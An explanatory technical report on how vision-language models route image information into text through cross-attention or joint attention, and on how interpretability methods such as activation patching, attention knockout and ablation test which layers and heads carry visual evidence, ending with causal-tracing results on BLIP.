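# Cross-attention heads and image-text grounding in generative vision-language models

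## How an image enters a language model

A generative vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. The introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into an image encoder, a language model that produces the words, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoded image. That mechanism is usually attention, in which one position in a network takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. An attention layer contains several units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

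Some people claim that heads in the middle and later layers of these models carry visual evidence into the answer. People also draw a head's attention weights as a heatmap over the image and take the bright regions as an explanation of what the model wrote. Both ideas assume that information can travel from the image to the text, and models differ in the routes it can take.

### From pixels to tokens

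An image first passes through a vision encoder. A common type, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, where each takes in information from the others, and come out as the image tokens. BLIP, a model from Salesforce Research, uses images of 384 by 384 pixels in the last stage of its training. With 16-pixel patches, each image has 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds one token for the whole image, which makes 577. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), a study of the model, reports the same total.

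By the time an image token leaves the encoder, it still corresponds to one place in the picture but also carries information about other places. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues tested this with pairs of scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). They ran both plots through a model and, at one layer of the vision encoder, replaced the vectors for the patches under one plot's data points with the vectors from the other plot. When they did this at the earliest layer, all three models they tested gave the other plot's answer every time. The replacement worked less often at deeper layers. They conclude that information about the points spreads across the tokens through the layers of the encoder.

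Text needs less preparation. The language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector at a given position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. An ordinary layer has two parts. Self-attention lets each position take in information from other positions in the same sequence, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position by itself. Both parts add to the hidden state and do not replace it, a rule that *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) spells out for LLaVA, a model described below:

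new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer's contribution therefore stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. During generation, the model's self-attention is causal, so a position can take in information from earlier positions but not later ones.

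### What one head computes

A head works with three sets of vectors. For each position that receives information it computes a query. For each position that supplies information it computes a key and a value. It gets all of these by multiplying the incoming vectors with matrices that training has fixed. The whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and d is the number of entries in one key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of receiver and supplier, and the score is high when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax turns each receiver's scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then mixes the value vectors in those proportions.

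Suppose a head is computing its output for the word "dog" in a question, and the picture has only three patches. Comparing the query for "dog" with the three patches' keys gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head returns 67 per cent of the first patch's value vector plus 24 per cent of the second and 9 per cent of the third. How much each patch contributes to the output also depends on its value vector. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. The weights always add up to one, so they are spread over the three patches even if the picture has no dog in it.

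The formula does not specify where queries, keys and values come from, and the designs differ on this point. In self-attention, all three come from a single sequence. From here on, this report uses "cross-attention" in the strict sense of a separate attention layer in which the queries come from text tokens and the keys and values come from image tokens. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes how text-to-image generators use cross-attention in the other direction, to tie the layout of a picture to the words of a prompt. The models covered here all output text.

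### Models with cross-attention layers

To answer a question, BLIP uses a question encoder followed by an answer decoder. Each of the encoder's twelve layers has a cross-attention step between the self-attention and the feed-forward network, where the question's tokens take in image content. Li and colleagues then pass the encoder's output to the decoder, which generates the answer. The decoder receives question vectors with image content mixed in, but not the image tokens themselves. Programmers usually call the decoder layers that read these vectors cross-attention too, but their keys and values come from question tokens, so they are not cross-attention in the strict sense. In captioning, there is no question to encode, and the decoder's cross-attention layers read the image tokens directly.

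DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) adds image input to pretrained text-only language models of up to 70 billion parameters. It freezes their weights so that training on images cannot change them. It then inserts new cross-attention layers, each with a feed-forward network attached, between the frozen layers and trains the new layers from scratch. Before the image reaches these layers, a separate module condenses the vision encoder's output into 64 image tokens, regardless of the image's size.

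Inserting an untrained layer into a trained language model would normally spoil its output. Flamingo avoids this with a gate. The model multiplies the output of each new layer by tanh(α) before adding it to the hidden state, where α is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the new layers add nothing at first, and the model produces the same output as the original text-only model. The image affects the output only once training moves α away from 0.

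Flamingo also accepts prompts with several pictures. Each text token can attend directly only to the most recent picture before it. Information from earlier pictures has to reach it through earlier text tokens, via the language model's self-attention. Alayrac and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than letting each text token attend to all the earlier pictures. Their models trained on at most five pictures per sequence and still gained from prompts with up to 32 worked examples. Some of that gain may come from the text of the examples, but the better results under the restriction suggest that a good deal of visual information can pass through the indirect route.

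Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in September 2024 with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, follows the same plan at a larger scale. According to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation, it adds cross-attention layers to the text-only Llama 3.1. Its code in vLLM, a program for running language models, has the same tanh gates as Flamingo. The 11B model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists cross-attention at layers 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from 0, and a fuller copy there gives a total of 40 layers with 32 heads each. A Hugging Face file derived from the 90B model lists 100 layers with 64 heads each. Its 20 cross-attention layers have the same spacing, running from layer 3 to layer 98.

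In both sizes, one layer in five takes in the image and the other four work on text alone. The smaller model has 8 × 32 = 256 heads that attend to the image, and the larger has 1,280. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) count 1,601 image tokens for a small picture and 6,404 for a large one, which the model processes as four tiles. These tokens serve only as keys and values. Layer 38 therefore receives the same image tokens as layer 3, though it applies its own matrices to them, and only the text representations change between the two layers.

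### Models that put the image in the text sequence

In LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a pretrained vision encoder called CLIP produces a grid of image features, and a single trained matrix converts each feature into a vector of the same length as a word's vector. These vectors join the words of the prompt in the input sequence. The language model's ordinary self-attention handles both from the first layer on, so the model needs no new layers. The paper mentions Flamingo's gated cross-attention as a more sophisticated option but leaves it for later work, because using a single matrix allowed quick experiments.

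This is joint attention. *VISion On Request* (Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues, 2026) represents an ordinary layer of such a model as a function that takes image and text tokens together and updates both, whereas its equation for a cross-attention layer updates only the text. The paper also measures how much the image tokens change between layers in LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the LLaVA family, using a similarity index on which 1 means no change. On ScienceQA, whose science questions mostly need only a rough impression of the picture, similarity stayed above 0.9. On DocVQA, which asks about the contents of document images, it fell to 0.6. The language model therefore keeps processing the picture after the vision encoder has finished, at least when the task calls for detail. If the picture comes before the question in the prompt, causal self-attention lets image tokens use information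 from other image tokens but not from the question.

A cross-attention head needs less computation than a self-attention head over the joined sequence of image and text tokens. For an image of 1,601 tokens and a question of 50, a cross-attention head computes 50 × 1,601 scores, or about 80,000. A self-attention head covers 1,651 × 1,651 pairs, or about 2.7 million, and roughly half that once the causal restriction removes the later positions.

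Joint attention is nevertheless the common design in open models in 2026. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL all use it. Bulat and colleagues treat it as the standard, and a year earlier Lee and colleagues described cross-attention models as relatively little explored. Meta used both designs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where images enter through cross-attention layers and speech enters as tokens in the text sequence.

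The need to save computation is also why cross-attention is coming back. In March 2026, Bulat and colleagues proposed VISOR, a modified LLaVA-OneVision in which most layers process only text. A few evenly spaced cross-attention layers bring image information into the text, and a few full self-attention layers update the image tokens. The team trained versions with different numbers of each on a model with half a billion parameters. With cross-attention alone, going from 6 to 10 layers raised the average score only from 63.3 to 63.5 on tasks that need coarse vision, and from 51.8 to 52.1 on tasks that need detail, such as reading documents and charts. Adding 7 self-attention layers to 8 cross-attention layers raised the score on detailed tasks to 58.3, while the score on coarse tasks barely changed, at 63.9. Each version was trained separately, so the comparison is fairly clean. It suggests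 that keeping the image tokens fixed is the main weakness of pure cross-attention on detailed tasks, at least in a model this small. *ViCA* (February 2026) also reduces the computation spent on vision, and keeps text-to-image attention in only eight layers, all in the shallow and middle parts of the network.

### What each design guarantees

In a cross-attention model, information from the picture reaches the text stream only through the cross-attention layers. If an experimenter set the output of all eight such layers in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to zero, the model would give the same answer probabilities for two different photographs paired with the same question. The prompt contains a placeholder token where the picture belongs, but this token is identical for every picture. In BLIP, the question encoder is likewise the only route for image information. In VISOR, the only route is the cross-attention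 layers and the full self-attention layers together.

That guarantees much about the layers as a group but little about any one of them. Suppose someone shows the 11B model a photograph and asks what colour the dog is. A head in layer 13 might add information about brown fur to the hidden state of the word "dog", and the feed-forward networks of the next few layers might turn it into something closer to the word "brown". An ordinary self-attention head in layer 20, which has no access to the image, might then copy it from "dog" to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The answer would depend equally on both heads, but a heatmap over the picture could show only the one in layer 13. Most of the other 255 heads that attend to the image might add nothing useful to this answer, or several might bring in the same information, so that no single one was necessary.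 The wiring is compatible with all of these cases. It also does not imply that the eight layers matter equally, and in the 90B model the ablations in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) indicate that the cross-attention layers do not.

In a joint-attention model, text tokens can attend to image tokens in every layer, so image information can enter the text at any of them. The content of one patch may also move to other image tokens before any text token attends to it. By the middle of the network, a high attention weight on the token for the upper left corner may therefore bring in information from elsewhere in the picture.

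## What grounding means and how a causal role is tested

A model's architecture limits the routes that image information can take, but finding out which heads carried the evidence for a particular answer requires an experiment. Researchers must also decide what the experiment should look for, because they use "grounding" to mean several things that need not occur together.

Spatial grounding means that a map taken from the model, usually an attention map, matches the region of the image that the words refer to. If a model writes "dog" and the brightest patches in the map lie on the dog, the word is spatially grounded. Causal grounding means that the output depends on the relevant visual evidence. To test for it, an experimenter changes the evidence, or blocks its path to the text, and checks whether the output changes. People also call an answer grounded when it simply matches the picture.

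### Cases where they come apart

When asked what colour the banana in a photograph is, a model can usually answer "yellow" and be correct without using the photograph. An answer produced this way is not causally grounded, because the model would give the same answer if the banana were green.

A model can still write acceptable captions after losing some of its access to the image. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports an experiment on PaliGemma, a joint-attention model from Google, in which researchers removed the heads that contributed most to vision. Another model, acting as judge, accepted 83 per cent of the intact model's captions and 66 per cent after 20 heads were removed. With 50 removed, the captions relied heavily on generic language habits. The 66 per cent can't be attributed entirely to guessing, because the remaining heads could still bring in some of the image.

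A model may also guess an object from its context, such as reporting a keyboard because the picture shows a desk and a monitor. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, screened for this by covering the target object with noise. They kept an image only if the model named the object in the original but not in the masked copy, which left 4,318 images. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, erased the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Of 6,403 annotated objects, 2,248 passed the same kind of test in all three of their models. The discarded share overstates the guessing, because it includes objects that a model never recognised as well as those it still reported after removal. It is still a reason to distrust accuracy on unscreened photographs.

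Suppose a photograph shows a clock at twenty past four. The attention map is bright on the dial, but the model writes "ten past ten", the time on most clocks in advertisements. The attention weights show which patches a head drew its mixture from, but not what the mixture contained or what later layers did with it. The wrong answer might still depend partly on the dial, in that replacing the clock with a vase would remove any mention of a time.

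A heatmap can also miss the relevant region when the answer is correct and depends on the image. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in an image and estimated how much each image token contributed to the answer. Most of the important tokens lay on the object, but a few lay in the background. One explanation they offer is that the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in tokens away from the main object. If so, an answer that draws on such a token would still depend on the dog in a photograph, even though the heatmap highlights part of the sky.

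Neo and colleagues replaced image tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token and counted how often the model stopped mentioning an object it had mentioned before. Replacing the tokens on the object, 12.6 of them on average, removed 33 per cent of the mentions. Replacing their immediate neighbours as well, 33.4 tokens in all, removed 72 per cent. Replacing the background tokens suspected of holding global information removed only 5 per cent. There were only about three of those per image, so the comparison is not quite even, but most of the information about an object seems to stay in the tokens on or near it.

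Naming an object does not require much information about its position. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the language model, LLaVA-7B's score for giving an object's position fell from 35 to 2 per cent, while its score for naming objects rose from 58 to 62 per cent.

### Overlap scores

The usual measure of spatial agreement is intersection over union, or IoU. For two regions A and B,

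IoU = area covered by both A and B / area covered by A or B or both

The intersection over union (IoU) of two regions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. An attention map has no edges, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off that turns it into a region, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose a dog covers 20 patches. If the experimenter keeps the 30 patches with the most attention and 15 of them lie on the dog, the two regions cover 35 patches between them, and the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. Keeping only the top 12, all of them on the dog, gives 12/20, or 0.60. Keeping only the top 4 gives 4/20, or 0.20, although all of them are on the dog too.

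Another option is to add up the attention weight that falls inside the object's outline. This needs no cut-off, but the score depends on the object's size. A head that spreads its weights evenly over 576 patches puts 3.5 per cent on a dog that covers 20 patches and 50 per cent on a dog that fills half the picture. A head's score is therefore evidence only when compared with the chance level, which is the share of the picture that the object covers.

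Researchers can also use IoU to grade what a model writes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ask their models for the coordinates of a box around an object, compare that box with the true one, and average the success rates at cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A box with an IoU of 0.75 passes the first two cut-offs. This score measures whether the model's answer is correct and does not evaluate its attention maps. The two uses of IoU are easy to confuse because papers and product demonstrations may describe a model with good boxes as "well grounded".

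### What makes a component a locus

An experimenter can test whether the whole model's answer is causally grounded just by changing the image, but has to intervene inside the model to find where the answer's dependence on the image lies. The aim is to find a locus, a component that carries a measurable share of the image's effect on the output.

A component is necessary for an answer if disrupting it breaks the answer. It is sufficient, relative to a particular corrupted run, if restoring it alone recovers the answer. Neither property implies the other. If two heads are duplicates, one may be sufficient without being necessary, since the other can still produce the answer. A head that supplies only one of two required facts may be necessary but not sufficient.

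Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures the size of a component's causal role by dividing an effect among the possible routes to the outcome. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the words for the subject. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, which is the total effect. They then restored a single hidden state, at the last word of the subject in layer 15, and the probability rose by 8.7 points, which is the indirect effect through that state. The indirect effect was therefore about 47% of the total effect.

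In a cross-attention model, the image can affect the text only through the cross-attention layers, so restoring the outputs of all these layers at every text position would fully recover the clean answer. The open question is how much restoring a single layer or head would recover.

### Activation patching

The restoration in that experiment is an example of activation patching. For a vision-language model, it needs two pictures and three runs:

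1. In the clean run, the model gets a photograph of a puppy and a question asking whether the animal is a puppy or a goat. The experimenter saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the same question with a photograph of a goat.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the goat again, but the experimenter overwrites one internal state, such as the output of one head, with the state saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

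The score compares the probability of "puppy" in the three runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run. Recovery is then (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, so the patch closed half of the gap in probability between the two pictures. Palit and colleagues applied this formula to BLIP, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues use a version of it called the "mediation fraction".

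A recovery of 0.5 does not mean that half of the visual information runs through the head. Two heads may each have a recovery of 1 if they carry the same information, or 0 if the answer needs both of them together. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a patch may overshoot the clean result or push the model the other way. This is likely when the gap between the clean and corrupted results is small. With a clean probability of 0.80 and a corrupted one of 0.78, for example, a patched value of 0.81 gives a meaningless recovery of 1.5.

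The result also depends on the scale. Before the final softmax, a model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and many researchers measure the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If "puppy" and "goat" share all the probability in the example above, the recovery on this scale is 0.56. The gap between scales can be far larger. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference most because components add their contributions to the hidden state, and logits are roughly proportional to those sums. But a patch that merely damages the model can raise the difference by lowering the logit for "goat", without raising the logit for "puppy", so they advise checking the two logits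 separately.

The result also depends on which state the experimenter patches. The output of the cross-attention step in layer 13 contains only what that step added, while the hidden state after layer 13 also contains what layers 3 and 8 added and what the layers in between computed from it. Restoring a late hidden state can therefore bring back the answer even if that layer added nothing from the image. Palit and colleagues patched hidden states in this way, and their noise experiments pointed to the last layers of BLIP. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with such coarse patches, then patching single heads, and finally using path patching, in which the restored state reaches only one chosen later component.

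Experimenters can also run the patch in reverse, copying a state from the corrupted goat run into the clean puppy run to see whether the right answer breaks. This tests whether the state is necessary, whereas the forward patch, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose a question about a red cup on the left needs the colour from one head AND the position from another. Restoring either head alone doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it, so only the reverse patch finds them. Now suppose one head OR another can supply "puppy". Restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one makes no difference, so only the forward patch finds them.

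### Noise or a matched picture

The corrupted run needs a picture that does not support the right answer. The simplest way to get one is to add random noise, as Meng and colleagues did with words. Palit and colleagues multiplied BLIP's image tokens by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, which typically makes the numbers in a token about five times as large as normal. They chose this strength because weaker noise made restoration trivial and stronger noise made it impossible.

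An input corrupted with noise may be unlike anything the model received in training. If the model's heads stop working normally as a result, a patch measures how the model recovers from a breakdown rather than how it tells a puppy from a goat. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the feed-forward layers that were two to five times as high as those from swaps, and a clear peak near layer 16 almost vanished with swaps. In a smaller GPT-2, one head that normally helps with the task appeared to harm it under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not say that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper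 peaks. They still recommend swaps, because the corrupted prompt is then one the model could ordinarily receive.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) applied this to images in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*. They used pairs of images whose labels differ in one element, such as "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass". In BLIP, these pairs and the older noise method highlighted different layers, so the choice of method affects any claim about where visual evidence enters.

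The labels in such a pair match except for the one intended difference, but the pixels match only roughly because the images are separate photographs, with different lawns and different light. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that vision encoders are robust to such variation. They also tried an image generator that repaints one part of a photograph, which keeps the rest fixed but sometimes adds oddities such as extra fingers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues make their corrupted picture by editing the object out of the original.

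A matched pair also limits what the experiment can find. Patching between a puppy and a goat reveals components that respond differently to the two. A head that responds to an animal lying on grass produces the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model would answer wrongly without it. To find that head, the experimenter would need another pair, such as the puppy and an empty lawn.

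### Attention knockout

While patching tests what a state contains, attention knockout tests whether information passes along a particular route. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to trace how text-only models recall facts. To stop one position from attending to another, they set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. They did this for all heads in a window of neighbouring layers (nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject of the sentence in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent.

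Knockout removes a patch's contribution and also increases the weights on the remaining patches, because the weights must still add up to one. Take a head with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on three patches. If the experimenter blocks the first patch, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the head returns a mixture that it would not normally produce. In a joint-attention model, blocking the whole image moves the weight onto text tokens. A cross-attention layer has no other tokens to attend to, so the softmax would divide zero by zero, and the experimenter has to set the layer's attention output to zero instead.

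Knockout assumes that the information has not yet been transferred at the blocked point, which may be false. If the colour of the fur has already reached the word "dog" in the question at layer 5, blocking the image at layer 20 changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on the picture. Blocking the image only for the last position can fail for the same reason, because that position can get the colour from the word "dog". Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore stop every token after the image from attending to the object's patches, in groups of four layers.

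*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this weakness. The experiment blocks all attention from text to image from a given layer onward, and finds the first layer where blocking can start with about half of the correct answers remaining correct. By that layer, the text tokens have already received the image information they need in about half of the cases. The method works only where information moves by attention, so the study excluded Qwen3.5, because most of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention.

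### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In zero ablation, the experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, which deletes one term from the sum that makes up the hidden state. The method does not require a second image, so it takes little compute and is easy to apply to many heads.

Replacing a head's output with zero can mislead, because zero may be a very unusual value for it. Suppose that a head always adds between 4 and 6 to some entry of the hidden state, depending on the picture, and that later layers have adapted in training to a value near 5. Setting the output to 0 removes the part that varies with the picture, which is at most 1 in either direction, but also shifts the entry by 5. If the answer becomes wrong, the shift may be the cause. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, here 5, so that only the varying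 part disappears. Neo and colleagues used an average token from 50,000 images instead of zeros, because image tokens in such models have much larger entries than text tokens and a vector of zeros would resemble neither. Kim and colleagues replace the image's keys and values with averages when they block a head's access to the picture.

Flamingo is a partial exception. Setting all its added layers to zero has a natural meaning, because it restores the original text-only model, which worked well without them. This reasoning does not extend to zeroing a single layer, since the trained model never ran with one layer missing.

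Even mean ablation removes everything that a component passes to later layers about the input, whether that concerns the object, the layout of the scene or the type of question. Patching with a well-chosen pair of inputs changes one of these and holds the others fixed, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation in most situations. When researchers do set a component's output to zero, a control helps. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the heads that patching had ranked highest and, separately, equal numbers of heads with patching scores near zero. Removing the top heads did far more harm, which random damage from zeroing would not explain.

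### Backup heads

All methods that remove one component at a time can miss heads that matter. If two heads bring in the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, and an experimenter could conclude that both are useless. Sometimes the second head does little until the first is removed, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect.

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the one for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

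Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after the main heads have been removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

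Heimersheim and Nanda are less worried, noting that backups usually make up for only part of the loss (about 70 per cent in the original work on the Hydra effect), so removing a main head normally still has a noticeable effect. That holds when one head dominates, but Kim and colleagues found that removing single heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B seldom changed the answer's logit much. They turned to removing many different groups of heads and fitting a linear model to the results. In a vision-language model, finding no effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

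### Right answers by an abnormal route

Successful patches can mislead too, because putting a state from one run into another may create a combination that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If all of a model's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the far right with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a patched state about 1.41 from the center, outside the circle.

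Patching a head's complete output avoids this problem, since the inserted vector occurred in a real run. The combination of head outputs may still be abnormal, with one head supplying information about a puppy and all the others about a goat. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use and still produces the expected answer. In the pernicious case, the experimenter would credit the patched component with a role it never plays.

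Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this danger by planting pathways in four text-only language models. These pathways stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test set but can become active when an intervention pushes the model out of its normal range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring how far the patched state lies from normal states failed as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the false successes.

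The results for models that nobody has tampered with are mostly reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only for a method that searches for a patch by training and that Liu and Chen had barred from using the genuine signal. These figures could be too low, because their test is unreliable when each unit stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The risk looks real but modest for ordinary patches between matched inputs.

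*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a better check than measuring distance alone. The study patched Gemma 3 and compared the patches with the natural variation between inputs, then with the same interventions one position later in the text. The patches moved both positions about equally far from normal but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption cannot explain this difference, although a hidden pathway at the first position still could.

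### Current advice on patching

Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 advice still covers most of what a careful study needs. They recommend patching with several kinds of corrupted input, choosing the patching direction according to whether the question is about sufficiency or necessity, and using more than one measure, including a continuous one such as the logit difference. Accuracy alone is inadequate during a search because it misses the effect of a head that raises the right answer from third place to second. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds control patches with unrelated states and a test on examples not used in the search. It describes evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it and the effect holds on new examples.

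Recent work on vision-language models increasingly follows this approach. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use knockout to narrow the search to a range of layers, patching to rank the heads, and cumulative ablation to check the ranking. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* compares the layer found by patching with the one found by knockout, and counts them as equivalent only if they are within two layers of each other, a threshold set in advance. It also trains simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal states, but counts a state as repaired only if patching it changes the model's answer.

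## Which cross-attention layers carry visual evidence

Experimenters can test the claim about middle and later layers fairly directly in cross-attention models by switching off some of the cross-attention layers and counting how many answers stay the same.

People also use the term "cross-attention" for models that have no cross-attention layers. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) reports the largest causal effects in "mid-to-late" cross-attention layers, but the experiment used LLaVA-1.5, a joint-attention model. The two layers that Thube singles out, 7 and 8, are about a quarter of the way through the 32-layer network. Thube took a state from a run in which the model had correctly rejected a false statement, such as one placing a couch above a teddy bear, and copied it into a run in which the model had accepted a false statement. About 23 per cent of 420 such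 patches corrected the answer. This result bears on why the model agrees with false statements, but because both runs used the same picture, it is weak evidence about where information from the picture enters.

### The first experiment on BLIP

Palit and colleagues presented their 2023 work as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They ran BLIP on COCO-QA, a set of questions about photographs with one-word answers. BLIP got 80 per cent of the colour questions right, but only 26 per cent of the location questions. It got just 3 per cent of the counting questions right, partly because it wrote numbers as digits where the dataset expects words. The researchers therefore traced 200 colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?"

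They added noise to the image tokens, then restored one hidden state at a time, which is the state of one token after one layer. The question encoder and the answer decoder each have twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. In the encoder, restoring a state helped much only at layer 11, where it helped for every token. In the decoder, it helped mostly at layers 9 to 11.

Palit and colleagues gave two possible interpretations. BLIP may process the image and question separately until the final layers. Alternatively, earlier layers may contribute, but the final layers override them, so restoring an earlier state barely changes the output.

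The decoder result cannot show where image information enters the model, because the decoder receives only the encoder's output. Layer 11 of the encoder is the last layer where image information can enter. That is late if one counts only the encoder's layers, but only halfway through the 24 layers from question to answer.

### Why restoring an early state may fail

BLIP's architecture suggests a third explanation, which Palit and colleagues did not test. After a state is restored at layer 3 of the question encoder, the cross-attention steps in layers 4 to 11 still attend to the noisy image tokens and add the result to that state. Self-attention also mixes in content from the other question tokens, which all carry noise. A state restored after layer 11 goes to the decoder without either source of noise being added. Restoring a late state would therefore work better in this test regardless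 of which layer the visual evidence normally enters at.

Suppose that only the hidden state of the word "color" matters, and that each of the twelve cross-attention steps adds one unit of evidence for "brown" if the picture is clean and nothing if it is noisy. Restoring the state after layer 0 brings back one unit, after layer 5 six, and after layer 11 all twelve. If the model needs eleven units to answer "brown", only layers 10 and 11 appear to matter, although all twelve contributed equally.

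The text-only experiments on GPT-2 that Palit and colleagues adapted had less of this problem because the noise entered once, with the words, and later layers had no separate source of noise. In BLIP, one could check this directly by restoring an early state and also repairing or switching off the cross-attention steps after it. Palit and colleagues proposed a similar test for future work, restoring the clean image at several points at once.

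### Matched pictures point to earlier layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues repeated the BLIP experiment with their matched photographs in place of noise. They also patched the cross-attention, self-attention and feed-forward network of each layer separately to show which of them produces an effect. Their questions offered two options, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and came from three datasets covering the contents of a scene, the state of an object and facial expressions. They used 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly, and put the right option first in half of them.

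With matched pictures, the feed-forward networks had their largest effects in the middle layers, and the effect of cross-attention peaked at layer 3, on the word for the correct answer. With noise, only the last layer stood out. Pictures edited by an image generator gave much the same pattern as the matched photographs, so how the second picture is obtained does not seem to matter, as long as it looks natural.

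These results indicate that BLIP takes in image information earlier than "middle layers" suggests. Feed-forward networks have no access to the image tokens, so the middle-layer effect must come from processing information that had already arrived. Layer 3 is the fourth of the encoder's twelve layers, so BLIP plausibly takes in much of the relevant evidence in the first third of the encoder and processes it in the middle third.

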